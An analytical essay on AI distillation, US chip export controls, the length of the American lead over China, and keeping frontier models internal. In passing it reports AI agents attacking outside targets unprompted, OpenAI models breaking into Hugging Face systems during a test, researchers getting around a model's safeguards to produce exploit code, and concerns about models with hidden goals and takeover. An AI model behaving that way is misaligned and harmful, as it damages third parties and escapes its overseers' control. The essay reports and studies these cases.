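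The controls may have failed to keep chips from Chinese developers, or they may have kept chips from them without slowing them down. Better enforcement could fix only the first problem. A fall in rental prices weakly suggests that overseas chips had mattered to Chinese developers. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% from the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, as Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Rental prices also fall for other reasons.

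### The case against relying on chip controls

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1's release, argues that the controls may speed up China's progress because they force Chinese engineers to use limited chips more efficiently, while American companies with plenty of chips have little reason to do so. If China later makes its own advanced chips, it will have the efficient methods as well. The paper concludes that the United States should try to outpace its competitors by investing at home rather than by hindering them.

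The argument that scarcity spurs invention has some merit, since many of DeepSeek's inventions suit chips with slow connections, like the H800. But the extra invention would have to make up for the experiments a company can't run, and American companies can adopt whatever DeepSeek publishes. CSIS points out that these companies use their efficiency gains to build more capable models, so cheaper training doesn't remove the advantage of having more chips. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors and says donations don't influence its findings. Three of the four sell cloud computing, so they have a stake in the rules.

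Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated, because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms reduce the need for computing power, and the benefits of AI depend increasingly on how widely a country uses it. It attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data rather than to the most advanced chips. Synthetic data often consists of another model's answers, so this is partly an argument that distillation can replace chips.

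Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute and doesn't propose abandoning them. It wants governments to add limits on the compute available for training, checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud, and restrictions on which queries customers can run and at what scale. Getting around all of these would be harder than getting around one. As a British think tank, it writes partly for America's allies, and it complains that frequent changes in US policy make it hard for them to plan. Its position is closer in practice to that of the controls' supporters than the title of its piece suggests.

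### The case for combining the two

Anthropic wants stricter chip controls and stronger action against distillation, and argues that each helps the other. It says a company needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so restricting chips should also limit effective distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, agrees that distillation lets Chinese companies partly get around the chip controls, but says that doing it on a large scale still takes substantial compute.

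Anthropic doesn't say how much compute distillation needs at minimum, and the amount depends on what the follower wants. Chip controls can't prevent modest distillation that takes two hours on 750 H100s, because any follower can get that much compute. Absorbing a frontier model's skills into a new model of similar size takes much more, so chip controls may still hinder it.

There is a reason to combine chip controls with stopping distillation whether answers are a substitute for chips or a complement to them, provided that stopping distillation is feasible and its drawbacks aren't too large. If answers are a substitute, stopping distillation makes chip controls work better. In the example, halving a follower's chips reduces its effective compute by only 20% while answers are available, but by 50% once they aren't. If answers are a complement, chip controls directly reduce the value of distillation.

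IAPS proposes to connect the two policies by adding companies that distil without permission to the Entity List. They would then need a licence to buy any American chips, and the default would be to refuse it. IAPS reasons that a ban from Claude does a company little harm, so the punishment has to take away something it values more. The precedents aren't encouraging. Z.ai, which was listed in January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu, has kept releasing competitive models. Just Security reports that some listed Chinese technology companies created new subsidiaries within weeks to continue the restricted business.

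Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies because they would hold back its competitors. IAPS doesn't sell models, but most of its evidence of distillation comes from companies that do. It acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much distillation helps, and still recommends action as a precaution.

Anthropic calls the chip controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes and distillation. This account is also difficult to disprove, because it treats a weak Chinese model as evidence that the controls work and a strong one as evidence that they need tightening. The new rule allows a fairer test. If BIS enforces it strictly and Chinese developers keep pace through 2027 without smuggled chips, that would be strong evidence against the claim that limited compute holds them back.

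### Why answers are harder to control than chips

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert agrees that stopping Chinese companies from hacking or jailbreaking APIs matters for America's lead. But he objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because he thinks it will stigmatise distillation in general, which universities and ordinary businesses need. A government can ban the sale of a particular chip to a particular country, but a ban on distillation would have to distinguish a rival's data collection from a student's research project, even though the prompts may be very similar.

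Distillation data is also physically harder to control than chips. Few companies make advanced chips, and a large cluster needs a building, a power supply and staff, whereas the 10,750 examples in the Shanghai Jiao Tong experiment would fit on a memory stick. A follower can also spread its purchases across many accounts. Anthropic identified about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February, and one proxy network, a service that resells access to models, ran more than 20,000 of them. The network mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic, and when Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours.

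Lambert has a stake in whether distillation is restricted. AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* introduces him as a post-training lead at the Allen Institute for AI, whose Olmo models were trained partly on other models' outputs. He has since left the institute. In *Interconnects*, he lists a vibrant ecosystem of open models among his goals. Broad restrictions on distillation would make that goal harder to reach.

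Providers have one advantage over customs officers because they see every request and can refuse to answer it, whereas a smuggled server may run for years without its maker knowing where it is. Chip controls and account bans don't have to be perfect to be useful. A company has to choose between experiments if it gets only half the chips it wants, and it has to keep finding new accounts if providers keep closing its old ones.

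## Can a strategy rest on a lead that leaks?

A lead that followers close within months is long enough for some purposes, such as repairing software before a rival can attack it. It is too short for the best-known strategies built on an American lead, several of which require one or two years.

### What the lead is for

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear, even if temporary, advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would develop AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that many very intelligent systems able to control anything virtual would be a source of power in many ways.

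In "Situational Awareness" (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also treated a lead as time in reserve, arguing that a two-month lead over China would leave no margin for safety, whereas a country two years ahead could use some of that time to make the technology safe. He expected China to close the gap mainly by stealing model weights and research secrets, so he wanted companies to guard both much more closely.

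In May 2026 Anthropic said it wanted the United States to have a 12–24 month lead over China in AI by 2028. It argues that democracies could use the time to set rules for AI, strengthen their cyber defences and bargain with Beijing. If the two countries were level, companies would feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments might hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic says such a lead "may be possible", but only if the United States and its allies stop both distillation and the evasion of chip controls.

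Amodei proposed another use for the lead in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for slower development because AI had begun to speed up its own improvement, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company. Democracies would then coordinate with one another, and with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

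In the essay, Amodei also says that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, a condition Shultz (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slow by more than that, Amodei argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. To protect the lead, he would stop sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on unauthorised distillation and tighten security at AI companies. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a general pause and repeated that the United States should seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

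### A simple model of the lag

Suppose a follower matches each of the leader's models τ months after its release, through distillation or any other kind of copying. If L(t) is the leader's capability in month t and the leader releases its models immediately, the follower's capability is

F(t) = L(t − τ).

The lag is always τ, however fast the leader moves. If the leader improves by g points a year, then

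capability gap = g × τ / 12.

At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a follower with a six-month lag is 7 points behind.

| What the leader does | Lag behind its best model | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Improves by 14 points a year | 6 months | 7 points |
| Speeds up to 28 points a year | 6 months | 14 points |
| Slows down to 7 points a year | 6 months | 3.5 points |
| Improves by 14 points a year but releases each model three months late | 9 months | 10.5 points |

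After a change of pace, the gap takes six months to settle, because the follower is still catching up with models from before the change. In the last row, the follower remains six months behind the models that customers can buy. The extra three months of lead benefit only those with access to the unreleased models.

The fairly steady gap since October 2025 is consistent with this model, but also with followers improving by 14 points a year without copying anyone.

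### What a leak does to a slowdown

A developer that only copied could never overtake the leader, so the danger in slowing down comes from the follower's own research. Suppose the follower can improve without a teacher, at some slower pace, and always uses whichever is faster at the time, copying or its own research. The table shows how long it would take to catch up from 7 points behind.

| Leader | Follower's own pace, points a year | If copying continues | If copying stops |
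|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 6 | 6 months | 14 months |
| Pauses | 10 | 6 months | 8 months |
| Slows to 7 points a year | 6 | Never | Never |
| Slows to 7 points a year | 10 | 20 months | 28 months |

Copying greatly shortens the full pause a leader can take. A leader facing the weaker follower could pause for 14 months if copying stopped, but for only six if it continued. If the leader slows down instead of pausing, a follower that depends on copying it slows down too. The leader could work at half pace indefinitely and stay ahead of the weaker follower, even if that follower copied every model. The stronger follower would eventually overtake it with or without copying, because that follower's own research is faster than the leader's reduced pace.

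The common claim that leakage makes it impossible for one side to slow down alone is therefore too strong. But Amodei wants to gain a year or two, and the best followers are three to eight months behind. The table shows why he combines slower development with a crackdown on distillation that would make the existing lead last longer.

Smaller delays could fit within today's lead. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help to build its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if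 it stayed in place. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a lead can provide enough time for safety. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince Beijing that its offer of an agreement was serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Stopping distillation could make a decisive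 difference to how safely the leader can proceed if alignment takes one more year, but if it takes ten, even Anthropic's 24-month target is far too short.

### How soon could the lead reach 12–24 months?

Suppose all copying stopped today, with the follower six months behind and the leader still gaining 14 points a year. The backward-looking lag, the time since the leader passed the follower's present level, can grow by at most a month each month. Even if the follower stopped improving, this lag would take 18 months to grow from six months to 24. The forward-looking lag, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, can jump immediately because the follower would be improving more slowly.

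| Follower's own pace, points a year | Forward-looking lag at the cut-off | Forward-looking lag two years later | Backward-looking lag two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 months | 46 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 8 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 12 | 7 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 14 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

Anthropic illustrates its target with a forward-looking lag, in which China would match the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. If copying stopped now, a follower improving by 10 points a year on its own would be that far behind by the end of 2028, but one improving by 12 points a year would not be, by either measure.

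Nobody has measured how fast followers would improve without copying. Early reports of delays after OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards suggest that followers slowed fairly little. Moonshot expects to slow much more if it can no longer use chips abroad, because the time between its major releases would double. If its rate of progress also halved, it would be close to the table's first row. A 12-month lead may therefore depend more on limiting followers' access to chips than on stopping them from copying models' answers.

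### When AI speeds up AI research

When progress is faster, a short lag means a larger gap in capability. If AI systems made the leader's research ten times as productive, so that it gained 140 points a year, a six-month lag would be a gap of 70 points, or five years of progress at today's pace. The index might not be reliable over such a range, but the leader could clearly do things in those six months that nobody else could.

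Some people expect such a lead to become permanent. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, as saying that a country that falls behind in self-improving AI may find it impossible to "ever catch up". Anthropic similarly argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods and then to "a durable lead in AI itself".

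Both arguments are weaker if copying continues. A follower that can match a self-improving model after six months has one too, though it has fewer chips to run it on. The same applies to an American company that falls behind a Chinese one but can use the Chinese company's models. Brose's prediction is more plausible if the leader keeps its best models to itself, or if the gap grows so large that a student can no longer learn much from the teacher, as happened with small students in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments.

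In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) recommends relying on compute instead of on better models. Parrack calls the lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling the models or by stealing weights or methods. "Overnight" is right for stolen weights, but distillation takes longer. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, between the Federal Reserve's estimate of five to one and the eleven to one in the study Anthropic cites. Distillation can't copy chips, though smuggling chips and renting them overseas reduce the advantage.

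More compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast. The American company could give up some of its current lead to improve safety and security, then match the Chinese company's pace with a fraction of its own chips.

Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If China spends half a unit on research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left to run models and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each matched China's research, the ratio would be 15 to 1. Parrack argues that several AI defenders could then oppose every AI attacker. Having more copies is less useful when a single successful attack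 is enough, as with an engineered pathogen.

### Does leakage discourage investment?

Anthropic describes distillation as free-riding on billions of dollars of American investment. The concern is that companies will invest less in new models if rivals can soon match them. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and sells for a year, earning $500 million a month until a rival matches it and $100 million a month afterwards. It earns $3.6 billion and makes a profit if the rival takes six months, but earns only $2.4 billion and makes a loss if the rival takes three.

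There is little sign of this effect so far. Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling every year while Chinese companies were allegedly distilling its models on a large scale. It might have invested more without the distillation. But a leader can respond to faster copying by releasing new models more often. By the formula above, if copying takes half as long, the leader has to move twice as fast to keep the same capability gap. Leakage may therefore cause companies to rush rather than stop investing, and rushing is the opposite of what the safety strategies need.

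### What can a few months buy?

The best example of a useful short lead comes from cyber defence. According to Anthropic, early access to its Mythos Preview model helped the developers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, almost 20 times their monthly average for that year. Moonshot took about six and a half months from the model's announcement to reach a similar level. If the Firefox developers had kept up that rate, they would have done roughly ten years' worth of repairs at their 2025 pace in that time.

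Few organisations can repair software that quickly, and users still have to install the updates. But even a short lead helps defenders if they get the new model first, and that head start matters more here than whether the rival eventually catches up.

Turning a better model into military power usually takes longer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a country also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained units before it can field AI-driven drones. A rival could match the model before the first drones left the factory. Anthropic argues that a government can field some new capabilities within weeks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and coordinating drone swarms. That is plausible for software, or for drones a country already has. Bauschard also objects to treating "the lead" as a single quantity, since one country might have the best models while another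 has more robots and uses AI in more factories.

Setting international rules probably takes even longer, because other governments have to agree to them. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the assumption that the decisive events will all happen within about two years, and notes that Amodei described a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025. If no such decisive period exists, being six months behind does China less lasting harm, and a larger lead is worth less to the United States.

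### Does seeking a lead cause the race?

Critics argue that trying to stay ahead produces the race that a lead is supposed to make safer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China serves the technology executives who promote it. Its examples include a full-page newspaper ad in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that America "must win the AI war". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that competition between the two countries has held back an international framework for AI safety.

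Amodei's September essay provoked this kind of reaction in China, where Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports a more specific objection from Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who said that Amodei accepts that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Shultz, an American critic, also accuses Amodei of implying without evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Anthropic was more careful in its May paper, writing that growing numbers of Chinese researchers are concerned but that their companies' safety practices still fall short of American ones.

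A large lead could also provoke a confrontation. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Beijing might see this as its last chance to act before the American lead grew further.

Anthropic replies that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead also accelerates the field, but he considers it more dangerous to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also welcomes a White House initiative to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The initiative shows that some cooperation is possible while export controls remain in place, though a hotline requires much less of either side than a joint slowdown.

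Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling", and to give up that threat in exchange for a deal in which both sides pace their development. Such a deal wouldn't require China to accept a permanent American lead, but Beijing could easily see the threat as another attempt at containment.

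Leakage makes an American lead less threatening to China. A government that expects to match each new model within six months has less reason to act pre-emptively, at least while models improve only modestly in that time. Stopping distillation and tightening the chip controls would give American companies more time to slow down safely even if China did not, but would also give China more reason to fear falling permanently behind. That fear could make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

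## Would keeping the strongest models internal stop the leak?

If Anthropic or OpenAI let only its own staff query its best model, followers would have to distil a weaker one. Epoch AI expects that they would then find it hard to keep up through distillation. The company could still use its best model for research and to train the models it sells. But this would only slow the leak, because the models it sells would carry some of the improvement, and followers could distil those.

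### Degrees of access

A company can also restrict a model without withdrawing it completely.

| Who can use the model | What a follower can collect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the reasoning visible | Answers and the full reasoning | Google's Gemini, at first |
| Anyone, with the reasoning hidden | Answers and perhaps a summary of the reasoning | OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models |
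| Anyone, but only through the company's own products | Whatever the product shows its user | An option under discussion |
| Vetted customers | Only what a customer passes on or loses to a hacker | Claude Mythos Preview |
| The company's own staff | Nothing directly | Anthropic's "Model 2" |

A company gives up the least by hiding its model's reasoning. In his Interconnects essay, Lambert suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google quickly stopped showing Gemini's reasoning. But rival labs can still train on the model's answers and on the actions its agents take.

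Lambert expects companies to sell models only through their own products if distillation becomes an extreme risk, but he doubts that any leading company will give up its API soon. How much this restriction would limit distillation depends on the product. A service that returns a finished report reveals only the report, whereas a programming agent that works on a customer's computer reveals every command it runs. When Anthropic announced the first campaigns in February, it didn't say whether the Chinese companies had used its API, its chat app or its programming agent, Claude Code. If they mostly used the app or Claude Code, closing the API wouldn't have stopped them.

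### Nine weeks of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. It restricted access mainly because of the model's hacking ability, rather than to prevent distillation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require the restriction. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said it didn't plan to release this model generally, but eventually wanted its users to have models of the same class, with new safeguards.

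That took nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. A follower with an account could therefore collect outputs showing most of what the model could do, except for the answers the safeguards blocked. If the White House's accusation about Kimi K3 is correct, Moonshot did so within weeks.

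Anthropic's staff had a head start of three and a half months on the public. OpenAI had earlier kept GPT-4 internal for six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research.

It is harder to say how much a company gains from such a head start. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Mythos Preview made the company's staff four times as productive on average. But Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for automated research, which is to compress two years of progress into one. People can finish their own tasks much faster without speeding up the overall research as much, because experiments still take time to run.

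### Eighteen days of export controls

In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly extended export controls from chips to the use of two AI models.

Anthropic received the order on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national without a licence, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) points out that this included its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

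The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The department let a group of American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

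The government could use the same power against distillation, although the order wasn't a response to it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to treat API access to a model as an export. BIS had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. If the department's reading of the law holds, it could require companies to get a licence before selling a frontier model's answers to anyone in China.

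Anthropic already bans the Chinese companies it accuses of distillation, and they allegedly got in through fraudulent accounts. A licence requirement would give American companies a stronger reason to check who their customers are, but it wouldn't make the checks reliable. In June, Anthropic could comply only by turning the models off for everybody.

The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*.

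### The case for keeping models internal

By November, some people inside the companies wanted to go further. Drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. They disagreed about whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training them altogether. One proposal was to keep the models internal but let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

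These employees were worried about losing control of the models, not about Chinese competitors. But a company might make the same choice for commercial reasons. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies would increasingly hold back their best models, because a model that can do AI research may be worth more to its owner than the fees from selling access to it. Withholding the model also keeps competitors from using it.

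### What would still get out

**Public models can gain abilities from internal ones.** In August Anthropic described an unreleased model, Model 2, that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it. If some of that data goes into training a public Claude model, a follower that distils the public model indirectly gets part of Model 2's ability.

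Suppose a company's internal model scores 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its public model scores 160. The company then uses the internal model to improve the public one. If followers can eventually match any public model, the company keeps only the lead its internal model still has over the improved public one. The last column converts that lead to time at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

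| Share of the 10-point difference passed on | New public model | Points still out of reach | Equivalent in frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 10 | 8.6 months |
| Half | 165 | 5 | 4.3 months |
| Four-fifths | 168 | 2 | 1.7 months |

A company can keep an ability from its followers only by also keeping it from its customers. Selling a smaller model with nearly the same abilities, as OpenAI does with its "mini" models, would therefore protect very little. A better option might be to hold back only particular skills, such as AI research, and sell the rest. Followers would then have to develop the withheld skills themselves, as Moonshot apparently did with hacking.

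**A rival can sell a model nearly as strong as the one the leader withholds.** If another company in the example sells a model that scores 168, followers can distil that model, and only two points remain out of reach, however little the first company passes on. Moonshot reportedly changed teachers when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, so a follower would probably look for the best model still on sale.

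American companies have been cautious at different times. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI was finishing a similar model, which it also planned to offer only to a small group (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, while Anthropic said it didn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic was loosening its restrictions, and said its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes this as a commercially friendly move. An internal-only policy would probably need an agreement between the leading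 companies, or a law, to last.

**Lost sales mean less compute.** A company can keep selling its older models, but customers may leave if a competitor offers something better. By Epoch AI's best guess for the growth of effective compute, having half as much compute as planned would set a company back about two months. That would cancel all of the protection in the table's last row and half of it in the middle row. A model without customers does leave more chips free for research, and investors will fund some companies without sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. But Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers to help pay their enormous costs.

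An attacker can still steal the weights of an unreleased model, and employees can still take its methods elsewhere. Even the existence of an internal model is hard to hide. On 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fortune (2026) reported that a data leak had revealed the model. A leaked draft announcement described it as far ahead of any other in hacking, so competitors could learn that such a model was possible.

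Companies sometimes reveal their internal models' outputs on purpose. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A follower can train on a published proof, although one proof is very little data. Companies that want credit for their internal models will keep showing what the models can do.

Keeping a model internal would prevent the most leakage if the model was far ahead of anything on sale, the company passed little of its ability on to the models it sells, and competitors held back their strongest models too. The company would also give up the most revenue then. Delaying release by a few months is easier to afford, and it leaves distillers about that much further behind the company's best internal model.

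### Less scrutiny and more concentrated power

A model that only its developer uses can still harm people elsewhere. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a supposedly isolated test with reduced safeguards. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) blame OpenAI for reducing the safeguards and isolating the test poorly, rather than models "going rogue".

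Outsiders have fewer chances to notice problems with a model that is only used internally, because it doesn't produce the user reports, independent research and press coverage that public models do (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site. Companies also often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which they train to comply with any request.

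The law provides only partial oversight of models that companies keep internal. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper object that both laws leave key terms undefined and require summaries of the risks rather than the underlying test data. A proposed federal law would allow enforcement only once a company releases a model. Keeping the most capable models internal could therefore leave them with the least oversight.

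Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. One is that a model with hidden goals could help build its successors and pass those goals on. The other is that a company whose models rapidly improve one another could gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. They want companies to test models for hidden goals before internal use, limit which employees can use them, set up two internal oversight bodies and share test results with government agencies.

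Companies can allow some scrutiny without selling access. Charnock and colleagues describe how a researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. They propose that companies publish summaries of their internal models' capabilities, uses and controls, and give the sensitive details to regulators. These measures would address much of the secrecy, but they wouldn't let anyone outside the companies use the models.

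AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that once models can automate most AI research, companies should release them to the public before using them for that research, which is nearly the opposite of an internal-only policy. According to the post, an AI takeover would be decided inside the company, when an unsafe model begins to design its successors, so delaying only the public release leaves that stage unprotected. The post adds that public release lets society see what is coming and spreads power more widely. It acknowledges that rivals could distil the released models, and calls the resulting help to their research "plausibly the biggest downside". Its best guess is still that the benefits are greater, but with considerable uncertainty.

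Anthropic partly agrees with the critics. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Axios in November, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed pretraining one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said only that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company committed to keeping its best models internal or ruled it out.

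### Countries without a frontier developer

The June order showed other governments how quickly they could lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski, at the University of Surrey in Britain, write that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning and had no contractual remedy. They argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, because defenders will need tools as good as the attackers'. Most countries can't build their own frontier models, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for them.

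Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, share computing capacity with their neighbours and use open-weight models as a fallback. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so if American companies withdrew their strongest models to stop Chinese competitors from distilling them, they could also push customers towards those competitors.
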